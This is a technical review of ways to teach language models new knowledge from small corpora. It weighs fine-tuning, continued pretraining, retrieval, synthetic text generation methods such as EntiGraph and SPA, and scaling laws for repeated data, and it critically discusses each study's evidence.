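Test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

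A model that has learned a training set of only known facts should therefore score about 44.2%. If half of the facts were unknown and the model has learned the whole set, the formula gives 36.4%. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

The effect also appears in newer models. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. As the models learned the unknown facts, their accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from its peak. Accuracy stayed steady when the training set contained only known facts, so the question-answer format alone did not cause the drop.

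To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented new entities and gave them either realistic names or random strings of characters. Facts about realistic names caused forgetting that grew quickly with their number, while facts about random strings caused almost none, even with a million of them. This suggests that new facts interfere with old ones that the model stores in a similar way. After learning that an invented city is in Greece, for instance, a model started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. If fine-tuning had caused forgetting mainly by teaching a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have done similar harm.

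This counts somewhat against Anthropic's explanation. The evidence is indirect because Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of old facts, while Anthropic asked about the new material. Neither Gekhman and colleagues nor Kaplan and colleagues trained on the same facts written as documents. If interference is the main cause, documents full of new but familiar-sounding names could do similar damage.

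The remedy depends on whether the owner wants the model to learn the new facts. If fine-tuning is only meant to teach a format, removing unknown facts or stopping early avoids most of the harm. Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, also works. In Kaplan and colleagues' main test, a model trained this way learned the format but only 1% of the new facts. If the model does need to learn the new facts, they recommend self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, saved a copy, and then continued training with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predicted probabilities. The model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty, and the loss of old ones shrank from about 15 points to about 2.

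### Teaching a value: the animal-compassion study

The largest reported advantage of documents over question-answer pairs comes from an attempt to teach a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 synthetic documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes and with being a helpful AI assistant. The documents, in forms such as institutional reports and policy papers, avoided telling the reader to care about animals. Other copies of the model were trained on question-answer pairs in which an assistant answered compassionately. On a benchmark of 26 questions about animal welfare, the document-trained model scored 77% and the question-answer model 40%.

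Brazilek and Tidmarsh advocate the cause they are studying. They work for a small organisation called Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, and their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum asks readers for funding. They acknowledge that the main weakness of the comparison is the large difference in how much training the two models had. The answers averaged 74 tokens and the loss excluded the questions, so the question-answer model trained on about 0.19 million relevant tokens, while the document model trained on 5.12 million, about 27 times as many. The study therefore compares two complete training recipes and can't isolate the effect of the format.

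The test itself is another source of doubt. Brazilek and Tidmarsh developed the benchmark alongside the document experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers. A model trained on 74-token answers may also write short answers, with less room for the considerations the grader checks for.

Most of the document model's advantage disappeared after ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions unrelated to animals. In one comparison after such training, the document model scored 47.9% and the question-answer model 41.7%. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the scores were 52.2% and 51.7%, which is no real difference. The question-answer model had risen 11 points from its starting 40% without any further training on animal welfare, so the benchmark probably measures general skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The study is good evidence that a modest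 set of documents can change how a model talks about a subject, but weak evidence that documents do this much better than chats. The change also may not survive the training that a base model normally goes through before release.

### Leaving the facts in the documents

Retrieval doesn't require the model to remember anything. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared it with continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. Their questions concerned events of 2024, after the models' training data ended, and each required combining several facts. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

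| Model | No training | Retrieval | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

If the retrieval score is used as a proxy for open-book accuracy, continued pretraining closed only 12% to 15% of the gap, while supervised fine-tuning closed more than 130%. Retrieval sometimes misses the right passage, so a model that had learned all the events could close slightly more than 100% of the gap. A figure above 130% suggests that fine-tuning taught the models something besides the events.

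The set-up offers some likely explanations. Two language models wrote questions about the same short passages, and Yang, Song and colleagues trained on one model's questions and tested on the other's, so many test questions may have closely resembled training questions. The fine-tuned models also had an added classifier that chose among the options without having to write an answer. Such a classifier can learn how correct options tend to be worded. The other models had to give the letter of the right option, and the continued-pretraining models had not been fine-tuned to do so.

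The choice of which parameters to train may also have limited continued pretraining. Yang, Song and colleagues used LoRA on parts of the attention layers and froze everything else. Kaplan and colleagues' attention-only models learned hardly any new facts. If the same was true in Yang and Song's experiment, continued pretraining was unlikely to store the events, and knowledge of the events contributed even less to the high fine-tuning scores. The retrieval result is the easiest of the three to trust because it doesn't depend on what the models stored.

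Retrieval also makes facts easier to update and inspect. Suppose the pump manufacturer changes the seal interval from 900 hours to 700. With retrieval, the water company replaces one page and the next answer can use the new figure. A model trained on the old manual needs more training, and may still give the old number afterwards. In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, Klila, Souihi and colleagues (2026) built a searchable graph of 3.4 million medical concepts and the relations between them. By consulting the graph, Llama 3 8B gained over 3 points on one set of biomedical questions and 5 on another without retraining. Users can inspect the relations that the search returned, and the graph's owner can update it at any time. The researchers tried continued pretraining only on the much smaller and older BERT models, so the study doesn't show whether it would have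 done as well on Llama 3 8B.

There are still reasons to train. Kou and colleagues point out that retrieval adds delay and may be unavailable or unacceptable for privacy reasons. A search tool can also miss a passage needed to answer a complicated question, or return irrelevant ones that mislead the model, as in the experiment with news articles. Some aims, such as a consistent tone or better judgement in unfamiliar situations, don't involve looking anything up.

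### A choice for each aim

The methods can be combined, usually with continued pretraining first, supervised fine-tuning second and retrieval when the model is in use. The table gives a sensible starting point for someone with a small corpus.

| Aim | Start with | Reason | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that rarely change | Retrieval if the application allows it; otherwise continued pretraining on many rewordings, then question-answer fine-tuning | The raw text usually gives each fact in only one wording, and questions cover only the facts that someone chose to ask about | Plausible answers with wrong details |
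| Answer format or tone | Supervised fine-tuning on facts the model already knows | Kaplan and colleagues found that models learned the question-answer format in the first epoch or two | New facts in the responses, which can damage old knowledge if training continues for too long |
| A skill | Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, with midtraining as well if billions of tokens are available | The gain in software repair from NVIDIA's midtraining took 500 billion tokens | Improvement only on tasks that resemble the examples |
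| Behaviour | Documents that explain the behaviour, then chats that demonstrate it | Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the two added up | Later training that removes the effect, as in the compassion study |
| Frequently changing information | Retrieval | The owner can correct a document without retraining the model | Searches that miss the right passage or return an outdated one |

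## Enlarging a small corpus with synthetic text

A language model can write hundreds of versions of an organisation's documents, which few organisations can do themselves. In what Yang and colleagues call synthetic continued pretraining, a language model (the generator) expands the raw corpus into a synthetic corpus that may be hundreds of times larger, and continued pretraining then uses the synthetic text. They closed about 80% of the gap with this method. Later comparisons suggest that a few well-chosen prompts work about as well as more elaborate methods, and that the choice of generator can matter as much as the choice of method.

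### How EntiGraph works

If a generator rewords the same article over and over, the new versions soon add little. Yang and colleagues designed their method, EntiGraph, to avoid this by giving each new text a different focus. It has four steps:

1. The generator reads one document, summarises it, and lists the people, places, objects and concepts in it. These are the entities.
2. A program forms every pair of entities on the list, and some or all of the groups of three.
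3. For each pair, the generator reads the document again and retells it twice, once with the emphasis on each entity. It then discusses how the two interact in the document. For a triplet it writes three retellings and a discussion. The prompt asks it to mention the document's title, so that each text makes clear what it is about.
4. Continued pretraining runs on all of these texts, in place of the originals.

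A document with n entities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triplets. With 20 entities, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triplets, so writing one text for each produces 1,330 new texts from one document. Each entity belongs to 19 pairs and 171 triplets, so 190 of those texts emphasize it. With 40 entities, there are 780 pairs and 9,880 triplets. Yang and colleagues covered every pair but only some of the triplets.

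The entities in the sentence about the pumps might be the Tarn Valley station, the Corvid 400 and the seals. The text about the station and the Corvid 400 would include a retelling centred on the pump, perhaps beginning "The Corvid 400 is the pump in use at Tarn Valley". This names the pump before the station, an order that never appears in the manual.

### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

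Yang and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to expand their 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million. They trained Llama 3 8B on the synthetic text for two epochs, with general text making up about a tenth of the training batches, then tested it on the 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the original texts.

Yang and colleagues compared EntiGraph with three simpler baselines. The first was the raw text, for which they tuned the number of epochs and the share of general text on separate questions, settling on four epochs. For the second, GPT-4-Turbo rephrased the articles many times, using three prompts that asked for easy, medium or hard language. The third turned the articles into questions and answers. They call this baseline supervised fine-tuning, but they trained on the questions and answers with the same procedure as the other texts.

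| Training text | Tokens | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.49% |
| Raw articles and books | 1.3 million | Below the untrained model |
| Rephrased versions | Up to 38 million | Clearly below EntiGraph, with a slower rise |
| Questions and answers | 28 million | Rose sharply to about EntiGraph's level |
| EntiGraph | 455 million | 56.22% |

Yang and colleagues show the results for the three baselines only in charts. They stopped generating rephrased text at 38 million tokens because the gap was already clear, so the gap at 455 million is unknown.

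The question-answer baseline in the paper's appendix appears to outperform EntiGraph when there is less synthetic text. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.99% accuracy for the baseline with 27 million tokens, while the fitted curve published by Yang and colleagues gives about 50.7% for EntiGraph at that size. EntiGraph overtakes the baseline only with far more text. Yang and colleagues argue in its defence that EntiGraph isn't tailored to question answering, and that questions and answers cost much more to generate per token.

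EntiGraph's accuracy rose log-linearly with the size of the synthetic corpus. Each doubling added roughly the same number of points, so each further point took more additional text than the last. On the fitted curve, accuracy rises by an average of about 1.5 points per doubling between 10 million and 455 million tokens.

Retrieval raised the Llama model's score to 60.35% without any continued pretraining, a gain of 20.86 points. EntiGraph gained 16.73 points, or 80% of retrieval's gain. The retrieval system was strong, supplying at least one passage from the right article for 99.63% of questions. But that passage may not contain the answer, and questions about a long story often depend on several scenes. A system that always found the right scenes might have scored higher, which would have made EntiGraph's share smaller.

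Adding retrieval to the EntiGraph model raised its score to 62.60%, 2.25 points above the base model with retrieval. Yang and colleagues conclude that knowledge from continued pretraining and knowledge from retrieval complement each other. But the gain is modest, and it may not justify the cost of generating and training on 455 million tokens when retrieval is available.

Multiple-choice questions could exaggerate what a model knows, so Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and asked them to summarise the articles given only the title and author. GPT-4 split each summary into separate claims and checked them against the article. When both models were asked for more detail, the one trained on raw text mostly added false claims. The EntiGraph model added more of the article's main points and only a few more errors, at a rate similar to that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

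In his dissertation, Yang repeats the experiment on a smaller and more technical corpus, the transcripts of 15 Coursera lectures (124,000 tokens). Expanding them to 32 million tokens raised accuracy on the course exams from 48.26% to 53.87%. Accuracy again rose log-linearly, but the gain was a third as large as on the articles and books.

### Why rearranging facts could help

EntiGraph's prompts are limited to what is already in the source, yet a language model learns more from the new text than from the source itself. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple mathematical model that represents knowledge as a set of links between entities.

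Suppose there are V entities, and the source contains each possible link from one entity to another with probability p. A language model trained on the source memorises those links and does not infer any others. If the manual links Tarn Valley to the Corvid 400, and the Corvid 400 to a 900-hour interval, the model learns both links but not the one from Tarn Valley to 900 hours.

Each round of synthetic generation picks a pair of entities at random and looks for the shortest chain of stated links from the first to the second. If there is a chain, the new text links the first entity directly to every other entity in the chain, and the language model memorises those links too. If there is no chain, nothing happens. Accuracy is the share of all possible links that the model has memorised.

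Let q be the chance that one round adds a particular missing link. After t rounds, that link is still missing with probability (1 − q)^t. If q is 1 in 1,000, the model has a 63% chance of knowing the link after 1,000 rounds. If q is 1 in 10,000, the chance is under 10%. Links between entities that are close together in the source tend to have a high q, because many chains pass through them. Averaging over all the links gives

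Accuracy after t rounds ≈ p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a_k)^t], summed over k = 1, 2, …

Here a_k = k/(V(V − 1)) is a possible value of q, and μ(k) is the share of reachable links that have that value. C is the share of entity pairs connected by some chain of stated links. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then more and more slowly as the remaining links become harder to reach, and finally levels off.

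The point at which the gains from synthetic text level off depends on how well connected the source is. In a large random source, chains of stated links connect about 88% of all pairs of entities when each entity has three links on average, but only about 34% when the average is 1.5. By this account, synthetic text can't teach a fact that doesn't follow from the source, and a manual of unrelated facts would benefit less than a connected narrative.

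Yang and colleagues then fitted a curve of this type, with three exponential terms, to their results. With x as the number of synthetic tokens in millions, accuracy in percent is

y(x) = 64.55 − 13.84 × 0.9989^x − 8.47 × 0.8961^x − 3.93 × 0.0546^x

The last two terms are almost zero by 50 million tokens, so nearly all the later growth comes from the slow first term. The curve gives 56.2% at 455 million tokens, 59.9% at one billion and 63.0% at two billion, and levels off at about 64.5%. At that level, the closed-book model would score higher than the same model with retrieval.

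These predictions deserve little confidence beyond the range of the experiment. At 455 million tokens the slow term had completed only 39% of its total change, so the ceiling of 64.5% is mostly extrapolation. The close fit is also weak evidence for the theory, because a curve with seven adjustable constants can match almost any smooth rise that gradually slows. The theory also assumes that a model learns a link after seeing it once, but real models seem to need many varied examples, so part of EntiGraph's benefit probably comes from restating links already in the original corpus.

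### Active Reading and SEAL

EntiGraph uses the same two kinds of prompt for every document. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) describes a method that adapts its prompts to each document. The generator first proposes ways to study the document, such as paraphrasing it, linking it to other knowledge, testing recall or drawing analogies, and then applies each one separately to produce training text. For the pump manual, it might propose a quiz for new engineers or a comparison of service intervals across stations.

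The second step needs only a short prompt. *EVE* (2026), which describes a project to build a language model for Earth observation, gives the generator a strategy and a piece of source text and asks for only the resulting document. The developers of Active Reading also used it on a far larger scale, generating one trillion tokens from Wikipedia to train a model called Meta WikiExpert. Wikipedia isn't a small corpus, but its rarer facts pose the same problem.

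*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, which uses reinforcement learning to improve the generator. The generator writes training text, called a self-edit, and a copy of the model trains on it. If the copy does well on a test, SEAL trains the generator to write more text of that kind. This raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5% in few-shot tasks, where a model has to adapt to a handful of examples rather than learn facts from documents.

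For learning facts, SEAL starts with passages from SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia passages with questions. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the generator gets a fixed prompt, such as an instruction to list the implications of a passage, and SEAL adds the original passage to the result. In that follow-up, the model writes its own prompts instead. Its figures for SEAL come from a rerun that didn't add the original passages, so they aren't directly comparable with the original figures.

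A small organisation may not have the test questions or the computing power that SEAL's reward requires. SEAL trains a fresh copy of the model on each candidate text, and the reward is that copy's accuracy on the questions. Tang and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding to repeat for every new domain. However, SEAL does very well when there is little synthetic text, and in that setting its text has outperformed text written by the much stronger GPT-4.1.

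### SPA: seven fixed prompts

Tang and colleagues asked whether any of this complexity is necessary. Their method, SPA, applies the same seven prompts to every document repeatedly and takes an equal number of tokens from each. The prompts draw on research into how people learn and include an instruction to keep strictly to the source. The table shows how well each prompt did alone on SQuAD, with 22 million synthetic tokens each.

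| Prompt | What the generator writes | Accuracy on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Key concepts | An explanation of the main concepts | 78.95% |
| Mind map | An outline of how the concepts fit together | 81.93% |
| Implications | Direct and indirect consequences of what the text states | 85.52% |
| Critical-thinking questions | In-depth questions with answers | 84.70% |
| Case studies | A case study based on the text | 83.57% |
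| Discussions | A conversation between two readers | 84.29% |
| Teacher-style | An explanation in the manner of a knowledgeable teacher | 83.68% |
| All seven | Equal amounts of each | 87.68% |

The full set did better than any single prompt, but some of its prompts may be unnecessary. With only the implications and critical-thinking prompts, accuracy on SQuAD was 88.19%. On the QuALITY questions that Yang and colleagues used, those two prompts scored 51.51% and the full set scored 52.26%. On both benchmarks, the difference from the full set is small enough to be noise, so someone short of time could probably start with those two prompts and lose little.

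Tang and colleagues then compared SPA with the other methods on three benchmarks, using the same number of synthetic tokens for every method on a given benchmark. For SQuAD, they used 200 passages and 974 questions, and expanded the passages to about 120 million tokens, or 4,000 times their original size. The synthetic corpus for QuALITY again had 455 million tokens. MultiHop-RAG has 609 articles, with questions that combine information from several of them, and its synthetic corpus had 15 million tokens. All scores for trained models are closed-book.

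| Method | SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B | QuALITY, Llama 3 8B | MultiHop-RAG, Qwen2.5-7B | MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.31% | 39.27% | 60.91% | 73.16% |
| Rephrasing | 86.86% | – | – | – |
| Questions and answers | 89.63% | 52.33% | – | – |
| SEAL | 74.23% | – | – | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.22% | 85.42% | 84.31% |
| Active Reading | 90.25% | 51.75% | 83.33% | 84.44% |
| SPA | 91.27% | 57.03% | 86.64% | 88.36% |

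SPA came first in all four columns, but some of its leads are tiny. Its one-point lead over Active Reading on SQuAD is about ten questions, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead over EntiGraph on QuALITY is even smaller, and that comparison isn't controlled. Tang and colleagues generated SPA's text with gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model, but took EntiGraph's score from its original paper, which used GPT-4-Turbo. SPA's lead of about four points on MultiHop-RAG with Llama is more convincing. The results support the modest claim that a simple method can match complicated ones.

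Active Reading lets the generator choose strategies for studying a text, and poor choices probably explain its weak result on QuALITY. Tang and colleagues took five documents and trained a separate model on the text from each strategy. Some strategies worked well, but many gave little improvement or left the model worse than before training. SPA's prompts had a higher average than Active Reading's strategies on all five documents.

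Rephrasing also looks much better in these results than in Yang and colleagues' experiment. It reached 86.86% on SQuAD, only 4.4 points behind SPA, and rewording also produced steady gains in the news-article experiment. The type of question may explain the difference. SQuAD answers are phrases from the passage, so a model mainly has to remember what the passage states. QuALITY's questions are about long texts and often require understanding how events relate, which rewording doesn't make explicit. So plain rephrasing may be nearly enough for a parts catalogue.

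On SQuAD, SPA scored 91.27%, closing more than 99% of the gap to the 91.38% that the untrained model achieved with the passages in its prompt. But this took 3,200 new texts for each passage, and the passages average only about 150 tokens. On QuALITY's longer texts, 350 times as much synthetic text as source text closed 80% of the gap. That result is probably a better guide to what happens with real documents.

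### Loss of diversity after reinforcement learning

SEAL scored higher on SQuAD than both SPA and Active Reading when there was little synthetic text. When Tang and colleagues increased the number of synthetic texts per passage from 5, SEAL's original setting, to 27, SEAL's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 70.74%, but by that point SPA had overtaken it. Increasing the synthetic text to 120 million tokens in total raised SEAL's accuracy only to 74.23%.

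Tang and colleagues read some of SEAL's texts and noticed that many were nearly the same in content and format. They measured this repetition in several ways, using text from five source passages. One measure was the compression ratio, which is a text's original size divided by its compressed size. Repetitive text compresses more, so a high ratio means low diversity.

| Method | Compression ratio | Accuracy on SQuAD at 120 million tokens |
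|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 19.2 | 74.23% |
| Questions and answers | 9.0 | 89.63% |
| Rephrasing | 5.1 | 86.86% |
| SPA | 4.4 | 91.27% |
| Active Reading | 4.2 | 90.25% |

SEAL's result has been described as diversity collapse. A plausible cause is that SEAL rewards a text for how much a model learns from it, but not for differing from other texts, so the generator can settle on one successful pattern and repeat it. This does little harm with five texts per passage, but with thousands, the model trains mostly on repeated material.

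This evidence comes from one method, SEAL, on one benchmark, and SEAL was designed for small amounts of text, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning must have this effect. Repetition also doesn't fully predict accuracy, since questions and answers were more repetitive than rephrasing but taught the model more. Rewarding variety as well might avoid the problem.

### What comes from the source and what from the generator

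When a strong model generates the training text, some of the improvement may come from that model's own training. Text generated about the Corvid 400 might add that worn seals cause leaks, which is true and useful. It might also add a typical service interval for pumps of that size, which could contradict the manual. Researchers therefore need to find out how much of a gain comes from the source documents.

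Yang and colleagues' trained Llama model scored about five points higher on the QuALITY questions than GPT-4, the generator, did without the texts, so it can't have got all of its new knowledge from what GPT-4 remembered about them. However, GPT-4 had each document in its prompt while it was writing, and may have included conclusions that follow from the document but that an 8-billion-parameter model wouldn't have reached by reading it.

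A better check is to use a generator no stronger than the model being trained. In his dissertation, Yang replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of the model he was training, and generated 334 million tokens. Accuracy was lower throughout than with GPT-4-Turbo, but it rose at the same rate per doubling of tokens, had not levelled off by the end, and still passed GPT-4's closed-book score. So most of the benefit doesn't depend on a stronger generator, though a stronger one helps.

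Tang and colleagues' SQuAD experiment points the same way. There Qwen2.5-7B wrote all the synthetic text and then learned from it, and its accuracy rose from 31% to 91% without help from any larger model. On QuALITY, however, the generator made a considerable difference. These results all use 27 million tokens:

| Generator | Questions and answers | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.47% | 52.26% |
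| GPT-4o | 51.31% | 55.49% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 52.99% | – |

Replacing gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4-Turbo raised the question-answer method's score by 5.5 points, slightly more than switching from that method to SPA did. When a study changes both the method and the generator, readers can't tell which one produced the gain. To isolate the effect of the generator's prior knowledge, researchers could have it write about the same entities without seeing the source, then train a second model on that text. Corpora of invented facts, such as the company profiles in the KItCAT study, are another good control.

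Generators also make mistakes. In their original paper, Yang and colleagues fact-checked some of the synthetic text and found no errors. For the dissertation, the researchers labelled a random sample of 150 sentences by hand. About 53% were subjective, such as interpretations of a character's motives. Of the rest, the source supported 94.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.9% to 98.6%. If these rates hold for the whole corpus, about one sentence in 40 makes a factual claim that the source doesn't support.

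That error rate may be acceptable for stories and journalism, but Yang and colleagues expect more errors with difficult material such as research papers. Occasional errors probably do limited harm when they differ from one text to the next, because the correct version appears far more often. But a generator that misreads a table could repeat the same wrong figure in hundreds of texts. Anyone generating synthetic text from a maintenance manual should at least check the numbers against the original.

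Yang also tested whether the generator was copying the source document. Of the eight-token sequences, 0.24% in the EntiGraph text and 0.51% in the rephrased text also appeared in the source. For two-token sequences, theSHARES were 23.40% and 21.35%. By this measure, the two texts differ from the source's wording about equally. EntiGraph's advantage on QuALITY must therefore come mainly from the connections it makes and the content it emphasises, and much less from new wording.

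### The cost of generation and training

The price of synthetic text depends heavily on which model generates it and how much text the model produces each time it processes the source. Yang and colleagues spent over $5,000 on 28 million tokens of questions and answers at September 2024 prices, or about $180 per million tokens. Each request included a whole article and produced only a short output, so they paid mostly for input tokens. EntiGraph's longer outputs made each generated token much cheaper. Tang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4-Turbo costs about 50 times as much to use as gpt-oss-120b.

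A cheap generator can make up for weaker text by producing more of it. On QuALITY, SPA with gpt-oss-120b scored 52.26% with 27 million tokens and 57.03% with 455 million, while SPA with GPT-4o scored 55.49% with 27 million. However, the larger corpus takes longer to train on. Yang and colleagues took about 41 hours to train for two epochs on 455 million tokens, using a machine with eight H100 processors. At the same speed, four epochs on the raw text would take about 15 minutes.

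Most small corpora would need much less time. Expanding a 50,000-token manual to 350 times its length gives 17.5 million tokens of synthetic text, and two epochs of training on it would take about an hour and a half at the speed Yang and colleagues report. Generating the text would cost roughly $3,100 at $180 per million tokens, or about $60 with a generator 50 times cheaper, which would leave plenty of money for checking it.

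## How often to repeat the corpus and when to introduce it

Developers must decide how many times to repeat a corpus, raw or synthetic, and when in training to introduce it. They face the same choice with documents about AI conduct. When a model trains on domain text alone, its predictions of new text from that domain tend to get worse after about five epochs. The model can repeat the domain text many more times without this decline when that text makes up only a few percent of a larger mix. Introducing the corpus at the start of pretraining works well for corpora of hundreds of millions of tokens, but a later start can be better for smaller ones.

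### Training loss, test loss and the gap between them

A model that passes over the same text repeatedly keeps getting better at predicting that text. To find out whether it is also getting better at the domain, researchers set some documents aside before training and measure the loss on those too. This is the test loss, and

test loss = training loss + gap

The gap between training and test loss is close to zero during the first pass, when every document is new to the model. On later passes the model can rely on memorised runs of words, which lower the loss only on the training documents, so the gap widens. Test loss keeps falling as long as training loss falls faster than the gap grows, then rises.

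Suppose that over three epochs the training loss on a set of manuals falls from 2.0 to 1.6, while the gap between training and test loss grows from 0 to 0.1. The test loss has then fallen from 2.0 to 1.7. If five more epochs lower the training loss to 1.2 but widen the gap to 0.6, the test loss rises to 1.8, and the model predicts manuals it wasn't trained on less well than it did after three epochs.

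Nearly all the research on repetition uses test loss, which is computed on documents held out of training. When each fact appears in only one document, the held-out documents contain none of the facts the model trained on, so test loss can't measure how well the model recalls them.

### What a repeated token is worth

The usual rule of thumb, that repeating text for up to four epochs works almost as well as training on new text, comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). They trained more than 400 models from scratch, varying the amount of unique text and the number of epochs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion.

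They summarised the results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth 10.5, and 40 epochs are worth 14.9. The value never exceeds 16 epochs, however long training continues, so 300 million unique tokens are never worth more than 4.8 billion fresh tokens.

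The formula can't represent harm from repetition, because D′ only grows as R grows. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that the formula greatly underestimated the loss of runs that failed midway through training, such as those with 44 epochs. Their rule of thumb also comes from models trained from scratch on only repeated text, so it doesn't transfer directly to continued pretraining.

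Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, supplied the missing cost. Their formula first counts every repeated token as if it were new, then adds a penalty for overfitting. In the simplest version,

penalty = P × R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The penalty doubles if the model is twice as large or the corpus half as large. For a model with 1 billion parameters, N/U is 3.3 with 300 million unique tokens and 333 with 3 million. The experiments stopped at 50 million unique tokens, so the exact penalty for a corpus of 3 million is a guess, but there is little doubt that it would be much higher. In the version that fits best, each extra epoch also does more damage than the one before.

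Stronger weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero at every step, reduces the damage. Raising it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, but slightly raised the loss for models that saw each text only once.

Lovelace and colleagues favour larger models and fewer epochs than Muennighoff and colleagues did. With 500 million unique tokens and equal compute, a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three epochs reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7. The model chosen with Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, which had 950 million parameters and was trained for seven epochs, reached 19.3. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that the earlier study borrowed from another team's experiments. When they refitted those constants to the earlier study's own runs, the two analyses agreed.

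### Domain text from the start or only at the end

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) tested whether an organisation should save its domain text for the end of training. The paper comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation.

The experiments used 1-billion-parameter models pretrained on 200 billion tokens, mostly general text from a corpus called Dolma. The three domain sets had about 300 million tokens each: MusicPile (largely tunes in a text notation), ChemPile (chemistry) and ProofPile (mathematical proofs). Some models were pretrained without a domain set. For others, one of the sets supplied 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the pretraining tokens. Every model was then trained on its domain set alone. This last stage, which the paper calls finetuning, is in effect continued pretraining without replay.

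The number of epochs during pretraining follows from three quantities:

E = T × δ / |D|

The number of epochs over the domain set is δT/|D|, where T is the total number of pretraining tokens, δ is the share that comes from the domain set, and |D| is the size of that set in tokens. If δ is 5%, a run of 200 billion tokens includes 10 billion domain tokens, which is about 33 epochs over a set of 300 million. At the same share, a smaller set would be repeated more times.

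| Domain share of a 200-billion-token run | Epochs over 300 million tokens | Epochs over 30 million | Epochs over 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 7 | 67 |
| 1% | 7 | 67 | 667 |
| 2% | 13 | 133 | 1,333 |
| 5% | 33 | 333 | 3,333 |

The models with early exposure therefore began the last stage with up to 33 more epochs on the domain set than the others. To keep the comparison fair, Baek and colleagues let every model repeat the domain set in that stage until its test loss stopped falling, and they tuned the learning rate for each. Early exposure still gave the better result in all three domains.

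| Domain set | Reduction in final test loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicPile | 2.0% | 1.75 times | 81% |
| ProofPile | 1.5% | 1.56 times | 133% |
| ChemPile | 0.8% | 1.40 times | 23% |

The MusicPile model needed about 114 billion pretraining tokens to match what the other approach achieved with 200 billion, a 1.75-fold saving. Accuracy on related multiple-choice questions also improved, by up to 6 points in mathematics and 4 in music theory.

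For the last column, Baek and colleagues pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on general text only and then trained it on the domain set. On ProofPile, the smaller model with early exposure did slightly better than this larger one. If a 1.5% reduction in loss is 133% of the gap, the larger model's advantage was about 1.1%, and the smaller model beat it by roughly 0.4%. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), a web summary of the study, states that the smaller model won "by 33%", which is a misreading of the ratio.

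The "fallacy" in the paper's title is the belief that adapting a ready-made model is the cheapest option. Pretraining a small model costs more at first, but the model is cheaper to run, and the paper estimates that the savings cover the extra cost after about 1 trillion tokens of use. Few small organisations will reach that. The comparison also favours pretraining, because the 3-billion-parameter model had seen only 200 billion tokens, while a company can download one pretrained on trillions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a company would do better to pretrain its own model.

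### Why mixed text tolerates more repetition

In the last stage, which used only domain text, test loss began to rise after roughly five epochs, whether or not the model had seen the text during pretraining. Yet the models pretrained with a 5% share of domain text had already seen it 33 times and still benefited. Baek and colleagues attribute the difference to the general text mixed in with it. At a 5% share, 19 out of every 20 tokens are general text, so most of each update goes towards fitting that text and the model memorises less of the domain set.

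Models with early exposure also started the last stage with a lower domain loss and needed less adjustment, so they overfitted less and lost less of their general knowledge. The size of this advantage may depend partly on weight decay. The last stage used almost none, and stronger weight decay might have let the models without early exposure train for longer before they overfitted, but the paper didn't test this.

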